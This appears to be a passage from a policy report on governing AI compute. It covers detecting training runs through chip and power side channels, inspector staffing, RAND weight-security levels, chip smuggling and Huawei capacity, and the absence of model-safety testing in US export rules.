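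Even the better figure would leave an operator with many false alarms. The program wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the runs that weren't training. If a cloud company had 1,000 jobs, of which 20 were training runs, the program would catch nearly all 20 but also flag about 30 jobs that weren't. That error rate is manageable if the company checks only its few largest customers, but not if it has to investigate all of them.

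The chip's own measurements also pass through software that the data center controls. An honest operator can still use them to monitor a tenant, but they are nearly useless for checking on the operator unless the chip protects them from tampering. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping a probe around the power cables of an H200. They distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97 percent accuracy across 930 five-second recordings. Their attempts to disguise training slowed it by 28 to 69 percent. But they tested only one chip, and an inspector would need physical access to install the probe.

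A meter for a whole building would be easier to install. Large training runs alternate between heavy calculation and communication about once a second, which produces a regular pulse in the power supply. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that used this pulse to detect at least 96 percent of undisguised runs, with a 1 percent false alarm rate. With the most effective disguise tested, 13 percent of runs escaped detection over a full day of monitoring, but in small-scale tests that disguise required 93 to 267 percent more computation to produce an equally good model. All the power data was simulated, however, and other machines with a similar rhythm would also set off the detector.

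These results are promising, and better than one might expect from such crude signals, but they don't settle the question for current frontier models. Rahman and Tajdari list supervised training and fine-tuning among their ordinary training runs, but not reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying out answers and getting a score. Reinforcement learning uses much of its computing power to generate the answers, so it may look more like inference.

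Privacy is the other difficulty. Power and temperature readings do not directly reveal a customer's code or data, so they are much easier to accept than an inspector who reads the files. But Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier research in which attackers used physical signals to recover models' designs and weights, and even users' text. A hospital or a rival AI company would want to know who keeps the readings and how detailed they are.

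Cloud companies could share information to spot a project that a developer has split among them, but *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) warns that US antitrust law may restrict such exchanges between competitors. A government office could instead compare reports from all of them. The customer-identification rule that BIS proposed in January 2024 might have supplied some of the information, but it never became final. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that without some such scheme, the US government cannot know how China uses its computing power.

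### Enough inspectors

Inspectors have to check what the operators report. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. If two inspectors spent a week at each site once a year, and each inspector worked 45 weeks a year, the larger sites would require 15 to 59 full-time inspectors and all the sites would require 444 to 1,333.

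BIS would not need to visit every data center, since many have no controlled chips or are in the United States. But as recently as 2024, it had only one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. An officer who did nothing but inspect sites could spend a week at each of 45 sites a year. BIS can add staff, ask embassies for help or require outside auditors, as the AI Diffusion Rule did for cybersecurity. It could probably inspect the few dozen largest foreign sites properly. A threshold of 758 H100s covers far more sites, so enforcement of the November rule will depend heavily on operators reporting themselves and on suppliers who fear losing their own access to chips.

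### Security for chips and model weights

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the result of the training without needing the cluster, so controlling where the training happened then achieves very little.

RAND, an American research organization, proposed five security levels for model weights in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). A developer at level 1 can stop amateurs, and one at level 2 can stop professional hackers looking for easy targets. Level 3 is meant to stop criminal groups and disloyal employees, level 4 the ordinary operations of the most capable states, and level 5 those states' highest-priority operations.

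*Governing Through the Cloud* judged that good commercial security probably stops opportunistic attackers but almost certainly not state-backed expert groups, which corresponds roughly to RAND's level 2. The AI Diffusion Rule required considerably more, probably around level 3 overall, with a few elements from higher levels. The core of its cybersecurity standard was FedRAMP High, which the US government uses for sensitive unclassified data. The rule also limited how fast data could leave the devices that store the weights, which resembles a measure RAND recommends against the strongest attackers. This comparison is rough because the rule is a list of requirements, while a RAND level is a judgment about which attackers a developer can resist.

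BIS never enforced those requirements. The November 2026 rule sets no general security standard for data centers, even for the American-owned sites that it exempts from its new country requirements. Officials can still write security terms into individual licenses, as Commerce says it did for the Gulf, but those terms are secret, so outsiders can't compare them with RAND's security levels. At most large sites, the developer and the cloud company decide how to protect the weights.

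Epoch AI estimates that smugglers also brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Its middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* also reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Differences in how the two countries keep statistics could explain some of this gap, as with the trade figures from Taiwan. Guards and cameras at a data center would not have stopped buyers who never intended to install the chips there.

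### Who has the chips

The United States has a very strong position in AI computing power. Epoch AI calculates that 72 percent of the computing power added since 2022 is there and about 10 percent is in China, including Chinese-made chips. It also reports that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 percent of the world total at the end of 2025.

Huawei, the obvious alternative supplier, can't yet replace Nvidia. Epoch AI expects Huawei's 2026 output to provide less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's. A major constraint is high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would be about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

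Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the Horinger site uses 170 megawatts and has 81,000 H100-equivalents of computing power, all from Huawei's Ascend chips. That is about 7 percent of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center by that measure, which implies that Colossus 2 has well over a million H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 uses 946 megawatts, so it gets roughly two and a half times as much computing power from each megawatt. Epoch projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. By then the American record will be far higher if it keeps doubling every seven months.

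Horinger has only 7 percent of the largest site's capacity, but its 81,000 H100-equivalents could perform 10^26 operations in about 36 days and match the Grok 4 run in six months if the Ascend chips reached 40 percent of their peak speed. Getting that efficiency from Huawei's hardware and software may be difficult. At that speed, a Chinese data center with no Nvidia chips could reach BIS's 2025 threshold for the most heavily trained models. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators. Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines this claim and several others.

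The US rules can't keep large training runs out of China, but they can limit their number and size. There are signs that Chinese developers are short of computing power. Z.ai has a new one-gigawatt data center for Chinese chips, but Tom's Hardware notes that China can put up such a building much faster than it can make the chips to fill it. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers after it launched its Kimi K3 model, to save computing power for existing ones. Large chip exports would ease the shortage quickly. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than its own factories could supply until 2028 or 2029. BIS had approved fewer than one million AI chips by May, and few had arrived by July.

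American terms should have more force in third countries, since Huawei has few chips to spare for anyone outside China. An operator in Johor or Riyadh that wants a frontier-sized cluster needs Nvidia or another American supplier, and will probably accept limits on its tenants. This dependence is the strongest argument for data-center rules and the main reason G42 agreed to such extensive terms.

The rules do not explain why AI computing is concentrated in the United States. The quotas meant to keep it there never took effect, yet most of the computing power added since 2022 ended up there. The largest AI developers, their investors and the biggest cloud companies are American, and they would have built much of their capacity at home under any export law. The rules probably made more difference to companies in China and the Gulf, which had the money for bigger clusters but had to wait for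 chips or do without.

The concentration also makes the domestic gap in the November 2026 rule more serious. The rule doesn't seem to stop Chinese developers from renting chips inside the United States, so most of the world's AI computing power is outside it. Its main effect may be that Chinese developers rent in Virginia instead of Malaysia, unless American cloud companies turn them away for other reasons or Congress gives BIS clearer powers over rentals.

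### Location and model safety

None of the export rules from October 2022 to November 2026 requires anyone to test the models that companies train. BIS asks about chips, owners, tenants, buildings and, in some cases, the number of training operations. The independent laboratories in the January 2026 rule test the speed and memory of the chips. Even the AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights depended on how many operations were used to train a model and whether its weights were published, not on how the model behaved.

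The closest thing to a safety requirement was President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which was not part of export law. According to Rahman and Tajdari, it required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, along with their cybersecurity and risk-management practices. Reporting is a much weaker requirement than passing a test, and President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

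An American company can train a model in Texas, at a site that raises no export question, without showing BIS anything about what the model can do. The model would be no more or less dangerous to its users if the company trained it in Johor.

Location can still matter indirectly. A government can more easily question, inspect or sue a developer within its borders, and strong security keeps a model's weights away from people who would remove its safeguards. BIS also hoped that slowing the spread of the largest clusters would give officials and developers time to prepare. That time helps only if someone uses it to test models and fix the problems discovered.

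A government could use data-center controls to require developers to give notice or obtain approval before a very large training run. *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests that cloud companies could refuse to provide the computing power until the developer proves it has done so. The cloud company could check that the approval exists without seeing the model, but it could not judge whether the model is safe. The government would therefore first have to decide which tests a developer must pass and who should run them.
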